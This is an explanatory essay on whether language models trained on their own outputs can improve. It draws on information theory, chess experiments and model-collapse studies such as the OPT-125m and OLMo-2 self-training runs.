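# Whether a model trained on its own outputs can become qualitatively more capable

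## What the loop is, and what "more capable" could mean

A self-training loop is a cycle in which a language model produces outputs, is trained on some or all of them, and then produces the next batch. One pass through the cycle is a round. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, give two reasons for the interest in such loops. Text and answers from human experts are expensive and in limited supply, and once a model matches its human teachers in a field, their feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve it. Generating a model's own outputs takes only computing time. Researchers disagree about whether training on those outputs can make a model able to do new things, partly because they use the words "able" and "new" differently.

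### From probabilities to text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. The model gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all four results. The probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

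The computer produces text by sampling. It draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. Because the draws are random, ten runs on the same question can give ten different answers, and a loop that selects among answers depends on that variety.

A setting known as temperature controls how much variety there is. The computer divides every score u by the temperature τ before applying the softmax, so that the probability of token i becomes

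p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ), with the sum running over all tokens j.

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and the probability of "that" falls to 0.02. At 0.1, the probability of "all" is 0.95, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) notes that lowering the temperature makes the text better but less diverse. This is a trade-off for a loop, because ten nearly identical solutions leave little to select from, but at a very high temperature most of the ten will be nonsense.

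The softmax gives every token a probability above zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every text within the model's length limit has some chance of appearing, however small. (Some systems cut off the least likely tokens before drawing, which can make the chance zero.) This makes it hard to state what a model "cannot" produce.

### How training changes the weights

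The scores depend on the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training changes. Jurafsky and Martin mention that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and that its developers trained it on over 15 trillion tokens.

Pre-training comes first and uses an enormous body of text, mostly human writing. At each position, the error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really comes next. In the example, the loss is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average loss. The training program always continues with the real text instead of the model's own guess, so a model in pre-training learns nothing from its own outputs unless someone has put model-written text into the collection.

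Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with good responses. The loss is the same, except that it usually counts only the response tokens.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training material. It attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from a second model that developers have fitted to human preferences. It may also come from an outside check, meaning one that doesn't rely on the model's own opinion, such as running a program or comparing a result with a known answer. The method is then called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement learning scores a whole response rather than one token at a time,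 and can also use bad responses by making them less likely.

If a correct attempt earns a reward of one and a wrong attempt earns zero, the simplest form of reinforcement learning does much the same thing as fine-tuning on only the correct attempts. Both methods can serve as the training step of a self-training loop.

### The four steps

Every loop of this kind generates outputs, selects among them, mixes the selection with other data, and trains a model on the result. Suppose a developer gives a model the problem 17 × 24 and has it write ten solutions. The developer checks each result against the known answer, 408, and keeps the two solutions that reach it. The developer mixes these with the solutions kept for thousands of other problems, and perhaps with some original data, meaning data that did not come from the models in the loop. Training then adjusts the weights so that solutions like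 those two become more likely. In the next round, four of ten might be right. The developer supplied the problem and a verdict on each attempt, but did not supply a worked solution.

The example also shows how a loop can stall. If each attempt at a problem has a one-in-five chance of success, all ten fail about one time in nine, and the round contributes nothing on that problem. If the chance is one in 10,000, this happens in about 999 rounds out of 1,000.

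Developers can vary each step. They can keep every output, filter outputs with an outside check, or rely on self-judgement, using the model's own scores or a vote among its answers. The mixture can contain a large share of original data or none. The updated model can be the one that produced the outputs or a different one. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation.

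Yang and colleagues divide the process slightly differently, adding a stage in which the model improves an answer while producing it, by searching or revising, without changing its weights. The model keeps none of this improvement after finishing the answer unless the answer goes into the training data. They define self-improvement as a process that runs without continuing human correction and in which each round builds on earlier ones. The definition allows teacher models, checkers and other outside components, so "self" means only that the loop runs automatically.

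### Three meanings of "more capable"

After several rounds the developer tests the model and finds a higher score. That could mean quite different things.

The model may have become more reliable at what it could already do. Before training, it solved the sum in two attempts out of ten, and now it solves it in nine. A user could have got the right answer from the old model by asking repeatedly and checking each reply. *KARL* (2026), a paper on training models to search for information, calls this kind of improvement by its common name, sharpening. Training has made the model more likely to produce good outputs that it could already produce. Sharpening can be very useful to people who need a correct answer the first time.

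A stronger claim is that the model now solves problems it practically never solved before. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines this formally. A model's capability boundary is the set of problems it solves at least once, given unlimited attempts and a fixed number of exchanges with its tools. Training expands capability if the trained model's boundary includes at least one problem that the original model's doesn't. It improves efficiency if both models can solve a problem and the trained one does so more often on a single try. A training run can have both effects or neither.

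However, the definition is useful only if it limits the number of attempts. If attempts are unlimited and every text has some chance of appearing, almost any problem with a written answer is inside the boundary from the start, and nothing a loop does could count as expansion. Qu (2026) sets such a limit in *Primitives and Paths* by asking whether successful solutions turn up within a feasible number of attempts, and "practically never" is best read in the same way.

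Whether a model appears to have gained a new ability can depend on how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model gives each correct token in a particular 200-token solution a probability of 0.95. It will then produce the whole solution about once in 28,500 attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.99, it will produce the solution about once in seven. (Real problems usually have many acceptable solutions, so the true success rates would be higher.) Judged by its token probabilities, the model has only become better at something it could already do, but someone who made a hundred attempts per problem would report a new ability. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim about new abilities means little without the number of attempts.

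The formal definition is also lenient in that a single newly solved problem satisfies it, even if the trained model can no longer solve ten others. Most people who ask whether a model has become qualitatively more capable mean something broader, such as whether it can now solve a whole class of problems that it couldn't before.

The two sides of this dispute have several names. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) contrasts reinforcement learning as an "amplifier" of existing skills with reinforcement learning as a "synthesizer" of new ones. Lambert describes an "elicitation" view, on which pre-training fixes most of a model's potential and later training draws it out. He expects this view to hold mainly where the later training is light. For the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, later training used only about 5% of the total compute, and Lambert expects such shares to grow. *Reward Modeling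 for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved.

Qu argues that the answer to this dispute depends on the state of the model before training. In some cases, the model already produces complete solutions often enough for training to amplify them. In others, it can carry out every part of a solution but hardly ever puts the parts together. For example, it may multiply single digits, add and carry correctly but still fail at long multiplication. In a third kind of case, the model lacks one of the parts. A loop could teach the model to combine parts it already had without adding any new ones. Here, that counts as something new if the old model practically never produced the combination.

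"More capable" can also mean that the model keeps improving round after round. A model that goes from 20% to 40%, then to 50%, 55% and 57.5%, improves in every round, but if each gain is half the one before, it will never pass 60%. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, reserves the word "recursive" for the stronger case where gains in a system increase its capacity to produce further gains, which repeating an optimisation many times does not establish.

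To become "qualitatively" more capable, a model must solve problems it could not solve before, and it must continue to improve. Greater reliability alone is not enough, because reliability can increase only until the model always solves the problems it could already solve sometimes. To improve indefinitely, the model would have to keep gaining the ability to solve new problems.

### A better model and a larger one

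Each round of training changes the values of the model's weights but not their number, so a model that starts with 405 billion weights still has 405 billion after any number of rounds. Its results may still be much better.

The distinction matters because, according to Jurafsky and Martin, a model's performance depends mainly on its size (the number of weights), the amount of training data, and the amount of computing. They report that for a fixed amount of computing, the best number of weights and the best number of training tokens each grow roughly with the square root of that amount, so a developer with four times the computing should about double both. A self-training loop adds data and computing but doesn't change the model's size. The rule doesn't establish whether a model's own outputs are as useful for training as human text.

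A developer has to build any larger system. One way is to create a new model with more weights and train it partly on the old model's outputs. Distillation usually goes in the other direction, from a large model to a small one. Another way is to join several models with a program that sends each question to one of them or combines their answers. The joined system has more weights in total, although no single model in it has grown.

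New models are often both better and larger than their predecessors, so it is easy to credit the loop with gains that came from size. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, but using more computing for the initial training still helps. Both may contribute when a new model outperforms its predecessor.

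### Two short answers

People often give one of two short answers to the question of whether such a loop can work. One is that a model that learns from its own outputs must decay, just as a photocopy of a photocopy loses detail with each copy. This decay is known as model collapse. The other is that language models can teach themselves, because programs became stronger than any human at chess and Go by playing against themselves.

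Each answer assumes a different kind of loop. One is like photocopying a photocopy, where everything is passed on, faults included, and nobody goes back to the original. The other is like a game, where the rules determine who has won. A loop around a language model can resemble either, depending on what enters from outside, which outputs the developer keeps, who checks them and who sets the tasks.

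## Where improvement could come from if no new data comes in

The mathematical argument against self-training is harder to dismiss than the idea that a self-trained model must decay like a photocopy. A model's outputs depend on its weights, and its weights depend on the training data. If nothing else enters, the outputs cannot contain information about the world that the training data lacked, so training on them cannot add any such information. The data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, is the precise form of this argument.

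### The data processing inequality

The theorem concerns mutual information, which is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a switch is in one of eight equally likely positions. Finding the position takes three yes-or-no questions, so the uncertainty is three bits. A text that always narrows the position to one of four fixed pairs, such as "five or six", leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the text and the switch share two bits of mutual information. In symbols, I(W; D) = H(W) − H(W | D), where W is the world, D is the training data, H is uncertainty and the bar means "given".

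Now a developer trains a model on that text, and the model writes about the switch. The world, the training data, the model and the outputs form a Markov chain, meaning that each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. For any such chain,

I(world; outputs) ≤ I(world; training data).

The model may write "the switch is at five". This is more specific than the text but adds no information, because the model had to guess and will be wrong half the time.

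Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves the theorem by counting one quantity in two ways. Take everything that the training data and the outputs O together reveal about the world. One can count the data first and then whatever the outputs add, or the outputs first and then whatever the data add:

I(W; D, O) = I(W; D) + I(W; O | D)

I(W; D, O) = I(W; O) + I(W; D | O)

The term I(W; O | D) is zero because the outputs came from the data and from random draws unrelated to the world. Someone who already has the data learns nothing more about the world from the outputs. Setting the two lines equal gives I(W; D) = I(W; O) + I(W; D | O). The last term cannot be negative, so I(W; O) cannot exceed I(W; D).

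Li, Sun and Deng (2026) apply this to repeated self-training in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*. If M(t) is the model after round t and nothing enters from outside, then I(W; M(t+1)) ≤ I(W; M(t)), so each round can at best preserve the model's information about the world, W. Sampling at a higher temperature doesn't help, because random draws add variety but no information about the world. Li and colleagues expect losses in practice because each round trains imperfectly on a finite sample.

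In an example from their own work, a judge model had to infer from a conversation what the user wanted and then decide whether a reply complied. They trained it repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts. The replies stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them after each round, until it rejected nearly everything. Each critique looked plausible by itself, so nobody inside the loop would have noticed the drift. They report no figures, and the theorem doesn't predict that a judge will become stricter rather than more lenient.

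*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the sceptical case further by arguing that training a model to match its own outputs doesn't improve it, however much text it produces. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, on this account, because that is still a way of processing existing data. To improve itself, a system would need to propose changes and test them against something other than its present outputs.

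### What the theorem leaves open

Nobody disputes the theorem, but its implications for a particular training loop depend on whether outside information enters the loop and whether information is what the model lacks.

Many loops are not sealed in this sense. If a signal S enters from outside, Li and colleagues show that the limit becomes

I(W; M(t+1)) ≤ I(W; M(t)) + I(W; S | M(t)).

The model can gain whatever information about the world the signal contains and the model doesn't. The signal has to stay independent of the model, and a judge gradually loses that independence if the developer retrains it on the model's outputs.

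The other gap is in the meaning of "information". Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could infer, so anything that follows from known facts counts as known. By this measure, someone who knows the rules of arithmetic has no uncertainty about the prime factors of 8,051. Finding 83 and 97 still takes some computation, and nobody knows how to factor a suitably chosen 600-digit number in a reasonable time. A model can likewise have all the information it needs to answer a question and still answer it wrongly, and training it to answer correctly adds no information by this measure.

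A model can become more accurate without gaining new information about the world. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 rounds of R-Zero, in which one model writes mathematics questions and another learns to answer them, treating its own most frequent answer as correct. Accuracy on separate test problems rose until round 4, levelled off and later fell, which suggests that such gains may not last.

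Improvement without new human text can come from contact with an environment, from selection by something outside the model, or from computation.

### Contact with an environment

A model that operates a laboratory instrument, or sets a price and records whether anyone buys, receives results that its training data did not contain. These results are new data, and how much the model can learn from them depends on how many it gets and how informative they are.

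Running a program may or may not give a model new information. If the program only does a calculation, the rules of the programming language already determine the result, and the computer saves the model the work. If the program lists the files on an unfamiliar machine, the result is new information about the world. Li and colleagues count proof checkers and program tests among the outside signals that carry information, but this is true of a proof checker only in a loose sense. The axioms already determine every verdict, so a model that knows them could in principle work out the verdict with enough computation. The distinction makes little difference to a developer who wants better proofs, but it affects what a model trained in this loop could eventually learn.

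### Selection, and what old outputs can carry

Suppose a model writes 1,024 answers and a person picks the best. Identifying one answer out of 1,024 takes log₂(1,024) = 10 yes-or-no questions, so the choice adds at most 10 bits of information, and it adds that much only if every answer was equally likely to be picked. If ten answers were plainly better than the others and equally likely to be picked, the choice adds log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. A random pick adds no information about quality. If the model picks for itself, the choice adds no information about the world that its weights did not already contain.

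A verdict of right or wrong adds at most one bit of information on average, and less when the outcome is predictable. If the chance of success is p, the limit is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per verdict. That is 0.72 bits for the model that solved 17 × 24 in two attempts out of ten, and about 0.01 bits for a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

Choosing among answers adds little information. A million choices, each among 1,024 answers, could add at most ten million bits, about the size of two novels stored as plain text. But all of those bits are about which answers are good, whereas most of the bits in a novel specify its exact wording.

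The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2025), in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, lists four reasons why old model outputs can be worth training on. First, they can teach a new model the older model's habits and typical errors, so that it treats the older model's text with suitable caution. Second, they can preserve information that is no longer available. Developers delete datasets or keep them private, and users give models documents that no other developer will see, so traces of both may survive only in the old models' outputs. Third, they can contain information that somebody added afterwards by choosing, editing or correcting them. Gwern gives the example of choosing one output from 1,024, and considers corrections of mistakes especially valuable. Fourth, they can contain the results of computation that the old model or its tools did to produce them.

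The list rests on argument rather than experiment, and not all of it applies to every loop. Lost information preserved in a model's outputs is useful to a new model with different training data, but a model that trains on its own outputs already has that information. In a loop with no people and no outside check, computation is the only source of improvement left on the list.

### Computation already done

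Chess lets us study computation almost in isolation. The rules determine the best move in every position, so a player who knows the rules has all the information needed to find it. But even grandmasters lack the time to work out all the consequences of the rules.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of that work a neural network could store. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, or about 8,864 days of continuous calculation. They then trained a network of 270 million weights to predict the estimates. To play, the network rates every legal move and a simple program picks the highest-rated one, without explicitly searching through later moves.

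The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, only 1.33% of which started from positions in its training data, so memory alone cannot explain the result. Stockfish had searched through possible continuations, and the network had learned to estimate the outcome of that search without doing the search itself.

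Stockfish's evaluation function descends from an earlier version that used human rules of thumb, so the network may have absorbed some human chess knowledge along with the computation. Copying stored computation also doesn't by itself make a student stronger than its source. In a tournament among programs, the network was rated 2299 against Stockfish's 2711, and under the usual rating formula a player that far behind can expect about 9% of the points.

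A model trained on its own outputs can improve further if it does new computation in each round. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, did this by searching, training on what the search found, and then starting the next search with better judgement. A language model can do something similar by writing many attempts at a problem, or one very long attempt, and training on the result so that it later reaches the answer faster. Gwern describes training on the best of n attempts as teaching one copy of a model to be as smart as n copies working together. This depends on a person or a program being able to tell which attempt is best.

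### Information for a reader with limited time

Standard information theory has no measure for what the chess network gained. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose one. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to a set of data X within a time limit T, and look for the program P that makes this sum smallest:

length of P in bits + average of log₂(1 / P(X)).

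The second part measures how much of the data remains unpredictable even with the program's help. It is like the training loss, expressed in bits. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first part the epiplexity of the data (short for "epistemic complexity"), which is the structure that a reader with limited time can find. They call the second part the time-bounded entropy, which is what looks random to that reader.

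A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("heads or tails, half each") predicts them as well as any other. A million repetitions of "01" also have almost none, because a very short program predicts them perfectly. Epiplexity is high when making the program longer keeps improving its predictions by enough to justify the added length.

Under this definition, computation can create information. A good random-number program turns a short seed into a very long string of digits. In the classical sense, the string contains no more information than the seed. But to a reader with limited time and no seed, the string is almost entirely unpredictable. Its time-bounded entropy is therefore close to its full length, although the new information in this example is useless noise.

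Finzi and colleagues used a simple program, an elementary cellular automaton, to generate data that language models could keep learning from. The automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which one of 256 fixed rules sets each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers took random rows of 64 cells, applied one rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The programs for rules 15, 30 and 54 are almost identical and take equally little computation to run, but the models learned very different amounts from them. Under rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30 they made no progress, because the result looked random to them. Under rule 54 they improved slowly for as long as training continued, which corresponds to high epiplexity.

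However, the automaton was a separate program from the model being trained. The experiment shows that calculation from simple rules can produce rich training material, but not that a language model's own outputs are rich in the same way. Measurement is also difficult. The easier method calculates the area between the training loss curve and its final level. It rests on a heuristic argument and typically gives values several times higher than a more rigorous method, which takes two to ten times as long. The two methods usually rank datasets similarly.

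Epiplexity also measures how much structure a model absorbs, not whether that structure is useful. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the final position either before or after the moves. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity. After further training on two other chess tasks, the position-first models were better at judging which side was likely to win but no better at solving puzzles. Similarly, a model could learn a lot about the cellular automaton rule 54 without getting better at arithmetic.

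### Averaging out errors

Computation can also extract a better answer from data in which nearly every source is poor. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small language models on records of online chess games, leaving out all players above a certain rating. The models saw only the moves and results, not the rules. Models trained with cut-offs of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player they had learned from, but only when the temperature was set close to zero.

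At a temperature of 1, a model that simply reproduces the players' mixture of moves should not outperform the best of them, because its expected result is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most popular move, which has much the same effect as a vote among the players.

Suppose that in some position 36% of players find the best move, and the rest spread evenly over eight different blunders, so that 8% make each one. A model that copies these proportions blunders 64% of the time. The best move is still the most common choice, because the players' errors differ, so lowering the temperature makes the model choose it more often. The formula from the previous section gives the best move a probability of 72% at a temperature of 0.5, and almost 100% at 0.1.

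Now suppose that 40% of the players choose the best move and the other 60% all make the same mistake. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the best move falls to 31%, and at 0.1 it falls to under 2%, which makes the shared mistake nearly certain. The model can't identify the mistake from the players' choices alone, so correcting it would take a search, the result of the game or some other way to evaluate the move.

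The experiment fits this account. A third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in that group's moves and suggest that its errors were less scattered. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 differs from one rated 2000 in more than random mistakes. The researchers also caution that the effect removes errors and is not evidence of novel reasoning.

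Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, treat this removal of errors as one of three ways for a model to surpass its sources, alongside selecting among skills and generalising from them. They found that diverse data helped, and a model that learns only from itself has less diversity to draw on. It can average out its random errors, for example by taking a majority vote among its answers, but once it gives the most popular answer every time, repeating the process removes no more errors.

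### Facts and skills

A model in a sealed loop, where no new data enters after the start, cannot learn facts about the world that do not follow from what it already has. If its data end in 2024, it cannot learn who won an election in 2025. It may guess correctly, but it cannot tell which guess is correct, and training on a guess will only make it more confident.

A model can work out facts that follow from its training data. For example, it could use known orbits to calculate the date of an eclipse that no training text mentions. In proofs, programs and chess, too, the rules already determine which answers are right, and the difficulty is finding them. A model that works out such answers slowly and then trains on them can become more skilful without receiving new information, and may learn to solve problems it practically never solved before.

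For a model to improve by training on its own outputs, correct results must outnumber or outweigh mistakes in its training data. Most text, unlike a game of chess, has no outcome that shows whether it succeeded, and a model that trains on everything it writes learns from its mistakes as well as its successes.

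## Training on unselected outputs, and how much original data to keep

In the simplest self-training loop, a model writes a large amount of text and the developer trains the next model on all of it, without selection. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that models in such a loop get worse in two stages. The models first lose rare content, and later their outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

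"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" names three errors that add up from round to round because each model learns the previous model's mistakes as if they were data. Statistical approximation error arises because any finite sample overrepresents some things and underrepresents others by chance. Functional expressivity error arises when a model is too simple for the data. For example, a single bell curve can't fit data that cluster around two values, even with unlimited examples. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may fail to find the best weights even when a good solution exists.

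### How rare content disappears

The first error is enough by itself to eliminate rare content. Suppose a word makes up a fraction q of a model's output, and the model writes M words, each drawn independently. The chance that one draw misses the word is 1 − q, so the chance that the word never appears is

(1 − q)^M, which is close to e^(−qM) when q is small.

If a word's share is q = 0.001 and the sample has M = 1,000 words, the word appears once on average, but the chance that it never appears is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If its share is five times as large, the chance falls to 0.7%. The next model in this calculation copies the frequencies in its training data, so it gives a missing word a probability of zero, and the word never returns.

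A word that survives one round can still disappear in a later one. If it appears three times in 1,000, its new probability is 0.003, and its count keeps drifting up and down at random from round to round. Given enough rounds, every word but one disappears, and the chance that a particular word is the one left equals its original probability.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long this takes. If a word appears λ times in the original data, the chance that it survives k rounds is at least

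1 − e^(−λ/k).

A word that appears 100 times at the start has at least a 99.99% chance of surviving ten rounds and at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 rounds. A word that appears only once has at least about a 10% chance of surviving ten rounds. The number of rounds a word lasts therefore grows roughly in proportion to how often it appeared at the start. Suresh and colleagues also tested simple models that predict each word from the few before it, generating a million tokens per round, and their estimates held up well.

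This is reassuring about common words but less so about rare facts, because a larger collection of text contains more copies of the word "river" but also many facts that appear only once or twice.

A neural language model only approximates the frequencies in its training data. It gives every token some probability, so a word missing from that data could come back, and it may have learned a pattern that lets it write a phrase it has never seen. But if the probability of a word or phrase is low enough, it will practically never appear in the next round's data.

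### Shrinking variety

Something similar happens to measurements such as people's heights. Suppose a program fits a bell curve to n heights by calculating their mean and variance, draws n new heights from the curve, and fits another curve to those. The calculated variance will be a little too high or too low, and the error carries over to the next round. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one. Although the factor averages one, the decreases outweigh the increases over many rounds. For example, an increase of 50% followed by a decrease of 50% leaves 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original variance. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance approaches zero with probability one.

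It may take a very long time. If σ₀ is the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance), Suresh and colleagues show that the chance of its still being above some value ε after k rounds is at most

(σ₀/ε) · e^(−k/(4n − 1)).

With 100 samples per round, this guarantees a 95% chance that the standard deviation has fallen below a tenth of its original value after about 2,100 rounds, although it may fall that far sooner. With a million samples per round, the same guarantee takes about 21 million rounds.

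The mean drifts as well. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the distance between the fitted curve and the original data, averaged over many runs of the loop, grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the drifting mean, not the shrinking variance, causes this growth. In any single run, though, the mean eventually settles, because its steps shrink along with the variance. The average distance keeps growing because in a few runs the variance becomes very large before it shrinks. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that such averages are of little use to developers, who can usually afford only one run, and defines collapse by the probability that a single run ends up far from the truth.

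### The OPT-125m experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and measured its perplexity on text it had not seen. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text reduced the perplexity from 115 to 34, which means the model became as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely ones.

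The researchers then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They fine-tuned the next model on the resulting artificial dataset, which was as large as the original. They ran the whole experiment five times.

In one version, they trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and kept no original text in the later training sets. They report that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, but don't explain why it started below the 34 they give for the model trained on real text. In the other version, they trained for ten epochs and added a random 10% of the original data in every round. They report only "minor degradation" and give no figure. Because the number of epochs also differed, it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the original data.

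A perplexity of 28 is clearly worse than 20, but still far better than the model's 115 before fine-tuning. The samples look worse than you would expect from these averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with confused sentences about architecture. By the ninth round, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers suspected that repeated phrases were the cause, so they penalised repetition, but this doubled the perplexity.

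More of the later models' text had a high probability under the first model, as the theory of disappearing rare content predicts. But the later models also produced some text that the first model would almost never have produced, so the collapse introduced new errors as well as reducing variety.

Two features of the design make the experiment hard to compare with the theory. In every round, the model wrote continuations of blocks of original text, so human writing still served as prompts even when it wasn't in the training data. The model also generated these continuations with five-way beam search, which keeps the five most likely partial continuations at each step instead of drawing tokens at random. This removes unlikely text much faster than random sampling would.

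### Larger models trained on their own text

OPT-125m is tiny by current standards, and perplexity on Wikipedia text doesn't measure what most people mean by capability. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* that studies reporting collapse usually use small models, unguided text generation and perplexity, while studies reporting improvement usually use stronger models, carefully designed prompts or filters, and tests of practical skills. To separate these factors, they repeatedly trained stronger models on their own outputs without carefully designed prompts or filters.

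The researchers used the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2, an open model whose training data is public. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens and then continued its pre-training on them. The researchers tested it on the original training corpus and on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. With no prompt, the results were as follows.

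| Model and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, average score | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B, perplexity | 11.04 | 11.34 | 11.65 | 11.84 |
| 13B, average score | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B, perplexity | 9.61 | 9.32 | 9.96 | 10.24 |

One table shows the 13B model's perplexity improving in the first round, but this entry may be a mistake. The paper's text mentions no improvement in perplexity, and a second table shows it getting slightly worse for the same model and setting, from 10.50 to 10.60.

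The losses are small, and the tables give no error ranges, so no single difference means much. But the average score fell in all three rounds for all six combinations of model and prompt length, with each text starting from 0, 3 or 64 tokens of the original corpus. In the 7B model without prompts, the score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 29.0 to 26.0, while the score on a broad multiple-choice exam fell by only 0.4. This would fit a loss of rarer facts, but in the 13B model the largest drop was on a reading test.

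Nakamura and colleagues tested whether a simple filter would help. They had the 7B model generate three times as much text as they needed, then sorted it by the probability the model assigned to it. The average score was 59.9 before this training. After one round, it was 59.8 with the likeliest third, 59.9 with the middle third and 59.5 with the least likely third. No third improved the average, and all three made perplexity worse.

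To check whether any further training with these settings would have harmed the models, the researchers trained the same models on a billion tokens from Dolmino, the corpus that OLMo-2's developers used for a later stage of training. The 7B model's average score rose from 59.9 to 60.6. The 13B model's average stayed at 65.3, with better perplexity but a lower score on the multiple-choice exam. Both models scored almost one point higher than their counterparts trained on their own text. This suggests that the self-generated text caused the harm, although the control is less convincing for the 13B model.

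The same table also shows a far larger gain, to 66.3, for the 7B model trained on a billion more tokens of its original corpus. The gain includes a 19-point jump on one reading test, and the model's perplexity matches that of the Dolmino run to three decimal places. The paper's text doesn't discuss this run, and the 13B model shows no such gain, so the figure is probably best ignored.

The researchers also examined why the models' own text was worse. They found no consistent link between the variety of the text and the resulting scores. They then had GPT-4o, another language model, compare samples of generated text with samples of the original corpus. For the 7B model without prompts, GPT-4o preferred the original in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third. This suggests that the quality of the generated text fell, to the extent that a language model can be trusted to judge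 training data.

Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a capable model can improve simply by training on whatever it writes. Neither of the two models improved over three rounds. This fits the argument that improvement needs new data, selection or computation, since the models wrote ordinary text in a single pass, without searching for better answers or checking anything. Nakamura and colleagues also conclude that the gains in successful self-improvement probably come from people who design the process and bring in "external intelligence". They didn't test such a process, so their experiments can't confirm this.

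### Replacing data or adding to it

In the version of the OPT-125m experiment without original data, each round's outputs replaced the previous training set. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers are more likely to keep old data and add to it, and shows that this makes a large difference.

Their mathematical example is a linear model, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The original data consist of T examples with random noise of variance σ². After fitting the first model, a researcher uses it to produce new answers for the same T inputs, adds fresh noise of the same size, and fits the next model. The error of a model is the average squared difference between its predictions and the true noise-free values. Fitting the original data once gives an error of

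c = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

More noise or more weights increase the error, and more examples reduce it.

If each dataset replaces the last, the second model starts from the first model's mistakes and adds its own. The new noise is independent of the old, so the squared errors add up, and the error after n rounds is n · c. (The first round is the fit to the original data.)

Now suppose the researcher keeps everything. Write w(n) for the weights of the model in round n. The earlier n − 1 datasets, taken together, have w(n − 1) as their best fit. The newest dataset has w(n − 1) + e(n) as its best fit, where e(n) is the mistake caused by the new noise. All the datasets use the same inputs, so the best fit to all of them is the average, in which the newest dataset counts for 1/n:

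w(n) = [(n − 1) · w(n − 1) + w(n − 1) + e(n)] / n = w(n − 1) + e(n)/n.

The mistake from round i therefore enters with a weight of 1/i, and its square with a weight of 1/i². The total error is

c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds c · π²/6, or about 1.64c, however many rounds follow.

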